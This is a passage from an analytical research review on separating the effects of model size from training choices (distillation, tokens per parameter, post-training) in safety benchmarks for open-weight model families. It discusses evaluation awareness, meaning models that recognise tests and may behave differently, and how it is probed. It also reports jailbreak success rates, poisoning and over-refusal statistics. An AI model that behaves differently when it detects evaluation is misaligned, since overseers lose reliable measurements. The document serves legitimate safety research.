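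The published figures for Gemma 3 27B also conflict. In the main results, 85.5% of its replies are rated safe, but in a table comparing two judges, the main judge rates only 13.5% safe. Several other models also score lower in that table, but none falls by nearly as much. In the breakdown by type of harm, Gemma 3's percentages for privacy fit a set of 76 prompts, while those of the other models fit a set of 246. All four Gemma 3 sizes fit the same counts, so the discrepancy affects comparisons with other families more than the trend within Gemma 3. The conflicting figures for the 27B are a reason to rely mainly on the rise from 1B to 12B.

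Deniz and colleagues found only part of this pattern in Llama 3. The 8B had an unsafe rate about 15% lower than the 70B's, but the 1B and 3B didn't continue the trend. They infer that larger models become less safe only at the top of the family. But the trend stops where Meta's training method changes. The 1B and 3B are Llama 3.2 models, which were pruned and distilled, and the 70B comes from yet another release, Llama 3.3. A change in training could have hidden a trend among the small models, or created the difference between the 8B and the 70B.

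### Evaluation awareness

Safety tests are less informative about a model that can recognise a test and behave differently during it. The ability to tell tests from real use is called evaluation awareness. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) reports that this ability follows a power law in model size, meaning that each doubling of size multiplies awareness by the same factor. The paper suggests that researchers could use this relationship to forecast deceptive behaviour in larger models.

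The study covers 15 models of 0.27 to 70 billion parameters, from the Gemma 3, Llama 3.1, Phi-3 and GPT-OSS families. It measures awareness from a model's internal activity and not from its replies:

1. The model processes 203 prompts, some resembling tests and others resembling ordinary use.
2. At each layer, the researchers average the internal activity for each kind of prompt. The difference between the two averages defines a direction, called a probe.
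3. They check how well each probe separates test prompts from ordinary ones in a second set of 400. The measure, AUROC, is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.
4. They keep the best layer for each model and plot its distance from 0.5 against model size.

The plot slopes upward, and the study concludes that size matters more than family. But it left Qwen2.5 out of the main analysis because of "anomalous awareness patterns", which it linked to earlier reports that Qwen models had seen test material in training. An appendix shows that awareness in those models did not rise with size. Gemma 3 27B also departed from the trend. Its best probe was at layer 3, close to the best layer of Qwen2.5 32B, and the study suggests that the two families may share an architectural or training choice that explains this.

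Contamination is a legitimate reason for caution about Qwen, but a law that holds only when Qwen is excluded is weaker than one that holds for every family tested. If training choices can remove the trend in one family, they could also have helped produce it in others.

*Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) looked at more sizes within families and found no simple power law. In Qwen2.5, the best AUROC was 0.711 at 0.5B, 0.792 at 3B, 0.690 at 7B, 0.754 at 14B and 0.730 at 32B. In Gemma 2, it fell from 0.756 at 2B to 0.660 at 9B and 0.586 at 27B. The study concludes that the signal's strength and its location in the network depend on the family.

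The largest Gemma 2 model has the lowest result, as in the data poisoning reversal. The 27B's lack of a teacher in pre-training is not enough to explain both results, because more than half of the fall in AUROC comes between the 2B and the 9B, both of which Google distilled. The missing teacher could account for at most the rest of the fall, from the 9B to the 27B.

In the 2025 study, the differences in training could have pushed the trend either way. Llama 3.1 8B was trained on many more tokens per parameter than the 70B, and the ratio also falls from the 1B to the 27B in Gemma 3. If longer training helps a small model represent the difference between a test and ordinary use, the trend would be flatter than the effect of size alone. If overtraining weakens the signal, the trend would exaggerate the effect of size. Neither study trained models of the same size on different numbers of tokens,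 so they provide no evidence on which is right. Google's technical report covers four sizes of Gemma 3 but not the 0.27B model at the bottom of the range, so it doesn't include the information needed to compare that model's training.

The method also slightly favours large models. Larger models usually have more layers, so choosing the best layer gives them more chances to get a high score by luck. Plotting the distance from 0.5 adds to this bias, because a probe that is consistently wrong counts as much as one that is consistently right. The bias may explain some of the upward trend in the 2025 study. It can't explain the decline in Gemma 2, where the 27B model has 46 layers and the 2B model has 26.

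Prompt format may also affect the scores. When the 2025 study tried three chat templates on GPT-OSS-20B, the default gave a substantially higher score than the other two. Templates differ between families, so part of the apparent difference in awareness between models could come from the prompt format. A probe may also detect the style of test questions without the model representing anything like "this is a test".

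### Do the members of a family share their post-training?

The claim in *aiXamine* that family members "differ only in size" supports a broader argument about safety. Deniz and colleagues plotted overall scores against size for Qwen3 and Qwen3.5, Gemma 3 and Llama 3. Scores rose quickly up to about 4B and then levelled off. In Qwen3.5, for example, the score rose by 14.4 points from 0.8B to 4B and by only 2.9 from 4B to 27B. They conclude that a model needs a minimum size to learn complex safety behaviour, and that above about 4B its safety depends mainly on how the developer aligned it.

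The *Qwen3 Technical Report*, cited as evidence of shared post-training, supports that claim only for part of the family, including the dense models from 0.6B to 14B. The levelling-off at about 4B lies within that range, so the change in post-training method at 32B can't have caused it. The report covers the generation before Qwen3.5, so it can't establish how each size of Qwen3.5 was trained.

The claim holds up better for Gemma 3, where Google distilled every size, although tokens per parameter still varied fourfold. It is weakest for Llama, whose scores come from the 1B and 3B of Llama 3.2, the 8B of Llama 3.1 and the 70B of Llama 3.3. The overall score rises by 7.9 points from 1B to 3B but by only 1.0 from 3B to 8B. Diminishing returns from size would produce this pattern, but so would distillation if Meta's use of the 8B and 70B as teachers brought the 3B close to the 8B.

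The overall score is also a poor measure of refusal. It averages nine scores, several of which, such as those for hallucination and secure code, depend heavily on general ability. Two of the nine are closer to what most people mean by a model's safeguards: safety alignment, which combines tests of refusal with tests for toxic output, and jailbreak robustness, which measures resistance to prompts designed to get around safeguards. Higher is better in every column.

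| Model | Overall | Safety alignment | Jailbreak robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 61.1 | 93.8 | 53.5 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 65.4 | 93.2 | 49.2 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 69.4 | 92.8 | 49.7 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 70.5 | 92.7 | 48.0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 63.9 | 97.0 | 67.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 71.8 | 94.3 | 58.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.8 | 96.6 | 55.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 74.0 | 94.1 | 47.8 |
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 59.0 | 94.8 | 54.5 |
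| Qwen3.5 2B | 63.5 | 96.3 | 62.8 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 73.4 | 85.2 | 98.6 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 74.9 | 86.6 | 98.8 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 76.3 | 85.6 | 99.5 |

The overall score rises with each increase in model size in all three families, while jailbreak robustness falls by 19.8 points from the smallest Llama to the largest and by 5.5 points in Gemma 3. The smallest models in those two families score highest on both safety alignment and jailbreak robustness, though one would expect them to score lowest if safety behaviour needed about 4 billion parameters. A small model may resist some jailbreaks because it can't follow them. One test, for example, hides harmful requests in codes that the model has to decipher.

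In Qwen3.5, jailbreak robustness rises by 35.8 points between 2B and 4B, while safety alignment drops by 11.1. Such a sharp change in both scores suggests a change in training or in how the models run more than a smooth effect of size. The models from 4B up write out their reasoning before they answer, which Deniz and colleagues noticed when the reasoning exposed private information in *SSP-Bench*. If the two smallest models answer directly by default, that difference could explain much of the jump.

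Some of the evidence that alignment matters comes from models of the same size. Distilling DeepSeek's R1 into Llama 3.1 8B lowered the Llama model's overall score by 21.9 points, more than twice the difference between the 1B and 70B Llama models. Deniz and colleagues attribute the drop to a form of distillation in which the student learns only from the teacher's text and is never corrected on its own. They also found that the distilled model's internal activity had little in common with the original's.

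Some of that drop may come from the test setup rather than from a loss of robustness. The distilled 8B Llama model scored 2.6% for adversarial robustness, on tasks such as deciding whether a review is positive or negative. Guessing should earn at least a third of the points on such tasks, so a score near zero suggests that the model often failed to give an answer in the expected form. The evaluation cut replies off at 2,048 tokens, and a model that reasons at length may not have finished by then. An R1-distilled version of Qwen3 8B scored 65.6% on the same measure, so distillation from R1 doesn't always produce such a low score.

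*The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* reaches a similar conclusion about alignment by comparing families. It tested 21 models, two of which also served as judges, on four benchmarks and found that refusal and compliance varied less within families than between them. On ToxiGen, Llama 2 7B refused 6.6% of harmless prompts and Llama 3.1 8B refused 8.6%, while each gave unsafe answers to fewer than 0.12% of toxic prompts. Qwen models refused few harmless prompts in every generation tested. The study infers that post-training goals shape safety behaviour more than architecture or size does.

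The main comparison follows 7B and 8B models across generations, so it is better evidence about steadiness over time than across sizes. The difference between families was also not statistically significant (p = 0.07 for refusing harmless prompts and 0.14 for complying with harmful ones). Results also depend on the benchmark. Llama 3 8B refused 11.1% of the harmless prompts in OR-Bench, which are written to look dangerous, and 4.2% of those in XSTest. This gap is larger than the change from Llama 2 7B to Llama 3.1 8B on ToxiGen.

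If families do have a stable character, similar post-training goals are only one possible reason. A developer may reuse the same pre-training data, safety examples or rules about what to refuse. It may also use one model to train another, as Meta did when it used Llama 3.1 405B to improve the 8B, so that the second inherits some of the first's behaviour. All of these would make the members of a family alike, and testing the finished models can't show which are responsible.

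One comparison in the audit is evidence that shared pre-training isn't the full explanation. DeepSeek made its R1 7B model by training a Qwen2.5 maths model on R1's answers. On OR-Bench, that model complied with 29.7% of harmful prompts, against 0.2% for Qwen2.5 7B. Closely related base models can therefore end up with very different safeguards. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the teacher, because Qwen2.5 7B also had Alibaba's own safety training.

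## Separating the effect of size from the effect of training

The reversed trend in Gemma 2 and the rising rate of unsafe replies in Gemma 3 each have several possible causes, and researchers are unlikely to identify the right one by running more tests on the same models. They can learn more by training new models that differ in only one respect. If that costs too much, they can choose more carefully which existing models to compare.

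### Changing the tokens at one size

The cheapest way to study overtraining is to compare checkpoints from a single pre-training run. OLMo's developers publish theirs, so anyone can give each checkpoint the same safety training and tests. Size, architecture and data source stay fixed, and the researcher pays only for post-training and testing. Ji and colleagues used this design with TinyLlama.

The main weakness of using intermediate checkpoints is that the learning rate normally falls during pre-training, and this fall may itself make a model more fragile. A checkpoint from the middle of a run has seen fewer tokens, but its learning rate also hasn't finished falling. Even a released model can have this problem. The learning-rate schedule for OLMo 2 7B was planned for 5 trillion tokens, but the main stage of training stopped at 3.9 trillion. Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024) needed a finished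 model for *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, so they trained OLMo 2 7B on another 50 billion tokens while lowering the rate to its planned final value.

*Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness* (2025) shows how the learning-rate schedule can confound a comparison. Quantisation saves memory by storing each parameter less precisely, and like fine-tuning it can damage a model. In 160M models whose learning rate fell gradually throughout training, the damage appeared to depend on the number of training tokens. The link was weaker in models whose learning rate stayed constant until a final drop. A researcher with only the first set of models might have attributed the damage to the extra tokens.

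With the second kind of schedule, a developer can run one long pre-training at a constant learning rate, branch off at several token counts, and lower the rate over a short final stretch in each branch. Every branch then ends with a completed schedule, without a new run for each token count. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) gives comparability between checkpoints as one reason for choosing this schedule. In a test on a small model, the schedule also reached a lower final loss than the usual gradual decrease in learning rate.

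Even a clean version of this design measures the effect of extra tokens at only one model size. Extra tokens could make a 1B model more fragile but have little effect on a 30B model.

### Changing the size

A researcher who varies model size also has to choose how many tokens to train each model on. Pythia, a family of research models from 2023, trained every size on the same text in the same order, so Pythia 12B had about a ninth as many tokens per parameter as Pythia 1.4B. Bergsma and colleagues instead kept the number of tokens per parameter fixed across their Celerity family, so the larger models were trained on more text.

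These designs measure different things. Suppose a behaviour follows this simple rule:

behaviour = constant + a × log(parameters) + b × log(tokens)

With a fixed number of tokens, the slope against size is a. With a fixed ratio, tokens rise in proportion to parameters, and the slope is a + b. If each doubling of parameters raised a refusal score by 3 points and each doubling of tokens lowered it by 3, a family like Pythia would show a clear rise with size and a family like Celerity would show no trend. Both results would be correct, and a developer could use the first to predict the effect of training a larger model on the same text, and the second to predict the effect of increasing parameters and tokens together.

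Estimating a and b separately requires models that vary in both size and amount of training. The Celerity family comes close, because Bergsma and colleagues trained it at three ratios (20, 80 and 234 tokens per parameter), with sizes from 300M to 3.9B at each ratio. The 300M model at the highest ratio, the 900M at the middle one and the 3.9B at the lowest were all trained on between 70 and 78 billion tokens. Researchers can therefore use the same family to compare sizes at a fixed ratio or at a nearly fixed token count.

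Bergsma and colleagues also adjusted the training settings to suit each ratio. When they divided each model's loss by its final value, the curves for different sizes lined up closely. This is a useful check that no size was badly trained, since the results of poor tuning in a small model could otherwise be mistaken for an effect of size. In the 1.8B run, a departure from the shared curve revealed a numerical fault long before the loss visibly rose.

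The fixed-ratio design takes fairly little compute at small sizes. A model with a tenth of the parameters needs a tenth of the tokens, so training it takes a hundredth of the compute, rather than the tenth it would take with a fixed token count. But the largest Celerity model has only 3.9B parameters, and Bergsma and colleagues compared the Celerity models with others on general ability, not safety.

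Bhagia and colleagues trained models of four sizes, from 190M to 1.3B parameters (not counting embeddings), at four ratios of training tokens to parameters between 20 and 200. They matched the learning-rate decay to the length of each of the 16 runs. They then used these models to predict the accuracy of a 7B and a 13B model, and came within 2 points on four of eight multiple-choice tests. The average error across all eight was about 4 points. Together, the 16 runs took less than 1% of the compute used for the two larger models.

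The same approach could work for refusal, but each of the 16 models would need identical safety training first. The models may also be too small to show the behaviour. A 190M model that can't follow a disguised request provides little information about whether a 13B model would refuse it.

Researchers also need to know how much two runs of the same recipe differ by chance. *DataDecide* (2025) covers 25 data mixtures and 14 model sizes, with three random seeds for each combination. For some mixtures, the accuracy of 1B models had a standard deviation of up to 2 percentage points between seeds. A gap of 2 or 3 points between two single models could therefore be due to chance, even if the test has thousands of questions.

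### The same model with and without a teacher

To isolate the effect of distillation, a researcher has to train the same small model twice, once with a teacher and once without. Lu and Liu did this for general ability. They trained both versions on the same text in the same order, starting from the same random seed, so only the teacher's signal differed. One of their 15 benchmarks, TruthfulQA, tests whether a model repeats popular misconceptions, but none measures refusal.

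Borkar and colleagues compared memorisation in the same way and repeated the training with three seeds. The memorisation rate was 0.07% with a teacher and 0.17% without one, with margins of error below 0.01 points. Distillation on text the teacher had written also passed on 2.7 times as many of the passages that only the teacher had memorised as distillation on the teacher's probabilities.

In *Can Model Compression Improve NLP Fairness?*, Xu and Hu (2022) made an early attempt to separate the two effects for toxicity. They distilled GPT-2 into six smaller models and found that toxicity fell steadily as the models got smaller. To check whether size alone could explain this, they tested three sizes of DialoGPT, a family they describe as trained from scratch, and found no such trend. They concluded that distillation was the cause.

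That conclusion is too strong, because DialoGPT belongs to a different family and is a poor substitute for a small GPT-2 trained without a teacher. The distilled models were also worse at predicting text, which Xu and Hu acknowledge could also explain the result. In one of their two tests, the distilled models' replies were about half as long as GPT-2's, so the toxicity classifier had less text to flag. *An Empirical Study of Metrics to Measure Representational Harms* (2023) found that distilled GPT-2 models with reasonable language ability had better safety scores than their teacher, while distilled versions of BERT barely improved. These comparisons still mix the effects of size and distillation, because the students are smaller than their teachers.

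*Can Native Safety Travel?* (Shang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest experiment on safeguards. The student was SmolLM2-1.7B, an ordinary base model, and the teacher was SafeLM-1.7B, a model of the same size whose developers had built safety into its pre-training text. The student wrote replies to safety prompts, and the researchers used the teacher's probabilities to correct it token by token. They then gave this student and an undistilled copy of SmolLM2 the same safety training, and fine-tuned both on harmless maths problems.

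The fine-tuning weakened both models' safeguards. The attack success rate rose by 11.58 percentage points in the undistilled model and by 5.00 points in the distilled one. Both have 1.7 billion parameters and the same original pre-training, so neither size nor tokens per parameter can explain the gap. The distilled model did get extra training on safety prompts, which could account for some of the gap. Shang and colleagues also tried a teacher that had learned safety only in post-training, and a student that learned from the teacher's replies instead of its own. They conclude that the benefit depends on both using a safety-pretrained teacher and training the student on its own replies.

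Distillation can also have the opposite effect. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, jailbreaks succeeded against the teacher, OpenAI's o1-mini, only 3.1% of the time. After Qwen3 8B was fine-tuned on the teacher's answers, the success rate against it rose from 5.7% to 8.3%. Any fine-tuning can weaken safeguards, so a before-and-after comparison doesn't show whether the teacher caused the increase. Still, the two studies show that the teacher and the method both matter, so a column marked "distilled: yes or no" leaves out too much.

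None of these experiments pre-trains a small model with and without a teacher, gives both versions the same safety training and then compares their safeguards. That is the test most needed to interpret Gemma 2. Google could run it, since training a second Gemma 2 2B without a teacher would take only about 1.5% of the compute used to train the 27B.

The Qwen team ran a similar comparison in post-training, using reinforcement learning and distillation on maths and code from the same 8B checkpoint. The distilled model scored 74.4% on a 2024 maths competition, compared with 67.6% for the model trained with reinforcement learning, and took about a tenth of the GPU hours (1,800 against 17,920). Running refusal tests on models trained in these two ways would help show whether the change of method between Qwen3 14B and 32B affects safety.

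### Fitting only the models that share a recipe

Researchers who can't train models can still avoid drawing one line through two different recipes. Gemma 3 4B and 12B make a good pair because both are distilled and their ratios are nearly equal. Qwen3 offers a longer series, with five dense models from 0.6B to 14B that share a post-training method and a sixth, the 32B, that went through the full process. A researcher can use this break as follows:

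1. Test all six models with the same prompts and settings, including whether they write out their reasoning first.
2. Fit a line to the five distilled models, with size on a logarithmic scale.
3. Extend the line to 32B and calculate a range for the score it predicts there.
4. Treat a 32B score outside that range as a sign that the change of recipe matters.

The *Qwen3 Technical Report* includes scores for all six models on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions. Post-training strongly affects this ability, though IFEval isn't a safety test. The table uses the scores measured with reasoning turned off.

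| Model | Post-training | IFEval score | Line fitted to the five distilled models | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | distilled | 54.5 | 57.1 | −2.6 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | distilled | 68.2 | 67.5 | +0.7 |
| Qwen3 4B | distilled | 81.2 | 75.9 | +5.3 |
| Qwen3 8B | distilled | 83.0 | 82.8 | +0.2 |
| Qwen3 14B | distilled | 84.8 | 88.4 | −3.6 |
| Qwen3 32B | full process | 83.2 | 96.6 | −13.4 |

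The 32B model scores 13 points below the line, but this gap is not enough to show an effect of the recipe, because the line is fitted to only five data points. The 95% range for the prediction runs from about 79 to 115, which includes the actual score and extends past the test's maximum of 100.

A straight line is also the wrong shape for these scores, which had already levelled off by 4B. Fitting on the log-odds scale, which keeps predictions below 100, reduces the shortfall to 7.5 points, and fitting a straight line to only the 4B, 8B and 14B models reduces it to about 4. Qwen3 30B-A3B, the distilled mixture-of-experts model, scored 83.7. The most likely explanation is that scores on this test level off at about 84, however the model was trained.

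A safety behaviour with a straighter trend could give a clearer answer, but there would still be only one dense model beyond the break. That model could depart from the line because of the recipe, its much greater depth or chance, and it could fall on the line because an effect of the recipe cancelled an effect of size. The slope through the five distilled models also combines the effects of more parameters and fewer tokens per parameter, so this procedure can detect a change of recipe but can't isolate the effect of size. Its advantage is that it requires only running the tests.

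### Using capability in place of size

Another option is to plot safety against a model's capability instead of its size. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) built a capability score from 14 benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and language. They put the results of dozens of models on a common scale, then found the weighted average that best captured the differences between models. This score accounted for just over 70% of the variation. They calculated it separately for base and post-trained models.

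Ren and colleagues examined whether safety benchmarks measure anything besides general ability. Among post-trained models, their capability score had a correlation of 0.83 with truthfulness on TruthfulQA and −0.73 with resistance to sycophancy, so more capable models tended to be more truthful on this test but also more sycophantic. Ren and colleagues point out that the correlations depend on which models and benchmarks go into the score.

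The score reflects training as well as size. Its correlation with the logarithm of training compute was 0.96, and compute depends on both parameters and tokens, so the score can't separate the effect of size from that of training. At six operations per parameter per token, Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.1 70B used the same pre-training compute to within 10%, but the Llama model has more than twice the parameters and was trained on about a fifth as many tokens per parameter.

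Adjusting for capability can also remove part of the effect that a researcher wants to measure. If larger models detect disguised harmful requests more often only because they understand language better, two equally capable models would do equally well, and an analysis that adjusts for capability would find no effect of size. That analysis would correctly show that size doesn't matter apart from capability, but it would miss that making a model larger improves its safety by making it more capable.

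Adjusting for capability score can also bring the training differences back in. If a small model has the same score as a large one, it probably had longer training, better data or distillation from a teacher model. Comparing the two then measures those differences along with size.

Comparing models by loss instead of size has similar problems. Models that split text into tokens differently can't be compared on loss per token, although Bhagia and colleagues reduce this problem by measuring loss per byte of text. Models with equal loss can also differ in how well they withstand quantisation. In *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness*, quantisation did less damage to versions of OLMo 2 7B trained at higher learning rates, even when their loss was the same.

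### Pooling many families

With enough released models, a regression could estimate all the effects together:

behaviour = level for the family + a × log(parameters) + b × log(tokens) + c × distilled

*Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (2025) shows how to collect much of the data. It records each open model's parameters, layers and training tokens, and the shares of its training data that come from web text, code, books and other sources. A study of safety would also need to record any teacher model and the post-training method. Collecting this information costs much less than training models, but the study would have to exclude families such as Gemma 4, for which some of it is undisclosed.

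The regression can estimate a and b separately only if it includes models of similar size with very different token counts, because within most families tokens per parameter fall as size rises. The 8B and 9B models of Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 meet this condition, but their three developers also used different data.

The effect of distillation is harder to estimate. In a family where every model had a teacher, such as Gemma 3, or where none did, the term for the family's level absorbs any effect of the teacher. Only mixed families help estimate c, and in Gemma 2 and Llama 3 the distilled models are always the smaller ones. The regression needs families in which some large models had a teacher and some small ones didn't. Adding more families with the usual pattern would make the estimate look more precise without separating the effect of distillation from that of size.

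Comparing across generations helps a little. Gemma 2 27B and Gemma 3 27B have almost the same size and ratio of training tokens to parameters, but only Gemma 3 27B was distilled from a teacher during pre-training. However, Google also changed the data and the architecture between them, so a difference in safety could have many causes.

### What a paper should report

A paper that presents a size trend could make most of these checks possible with one extra table. For each model, it should give:

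- the exact release, such as Llama 3.2 3B instead of "Llama 3", and whether it is a base model;
- total and active parameters, and whether the count includes embeddings;
- pre-training tokens, marked as exact, approximate or an upper limit;
- any teacher or parent model, the stage at which the developer used it, and whether the student learned from text or probabilities;
- for checkpoints, whether the learning rate had finished falling.

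The paper should also show each family's points separately, mark where the training recipe changes, and report the slope again without the models beyond that change. If a developer hasn't published a detail, the table should list it as unpublished, which is more useful than assuming that the models are alike.

### Does this matter to someone choosing a model?

Unadjusted rates are enough to describe particular released models or choose between them. A company choosing between Gemma 3 4B and 12B can compare their unsafe rates of 8.6% and 15.6% without knowing what caused the gap. Adjusting the rates for training tokens or distillation would make them less useful to the company, because it can only deploy the models as they were trained.

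Whether the trend comes from size or training matters when someone uses it to predict the results of an untested model. If the developer keeps the same training recipe, the unadjusted trend may still predict well. But the recipe is most likely to differ for a new largest model, which may have no larger model in the family to be distilled from. Recipes also change between generations, as they did between Gemma 2 and Gemma 3.

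Separating the two effects also matters to a developer trying to fix a problem. If small models are easy to poison because they have few parameters, the developer may have to use a larger model or add other defences. If the vulnerability comes from the teacher model, changing the teacher could make the same small model safer.
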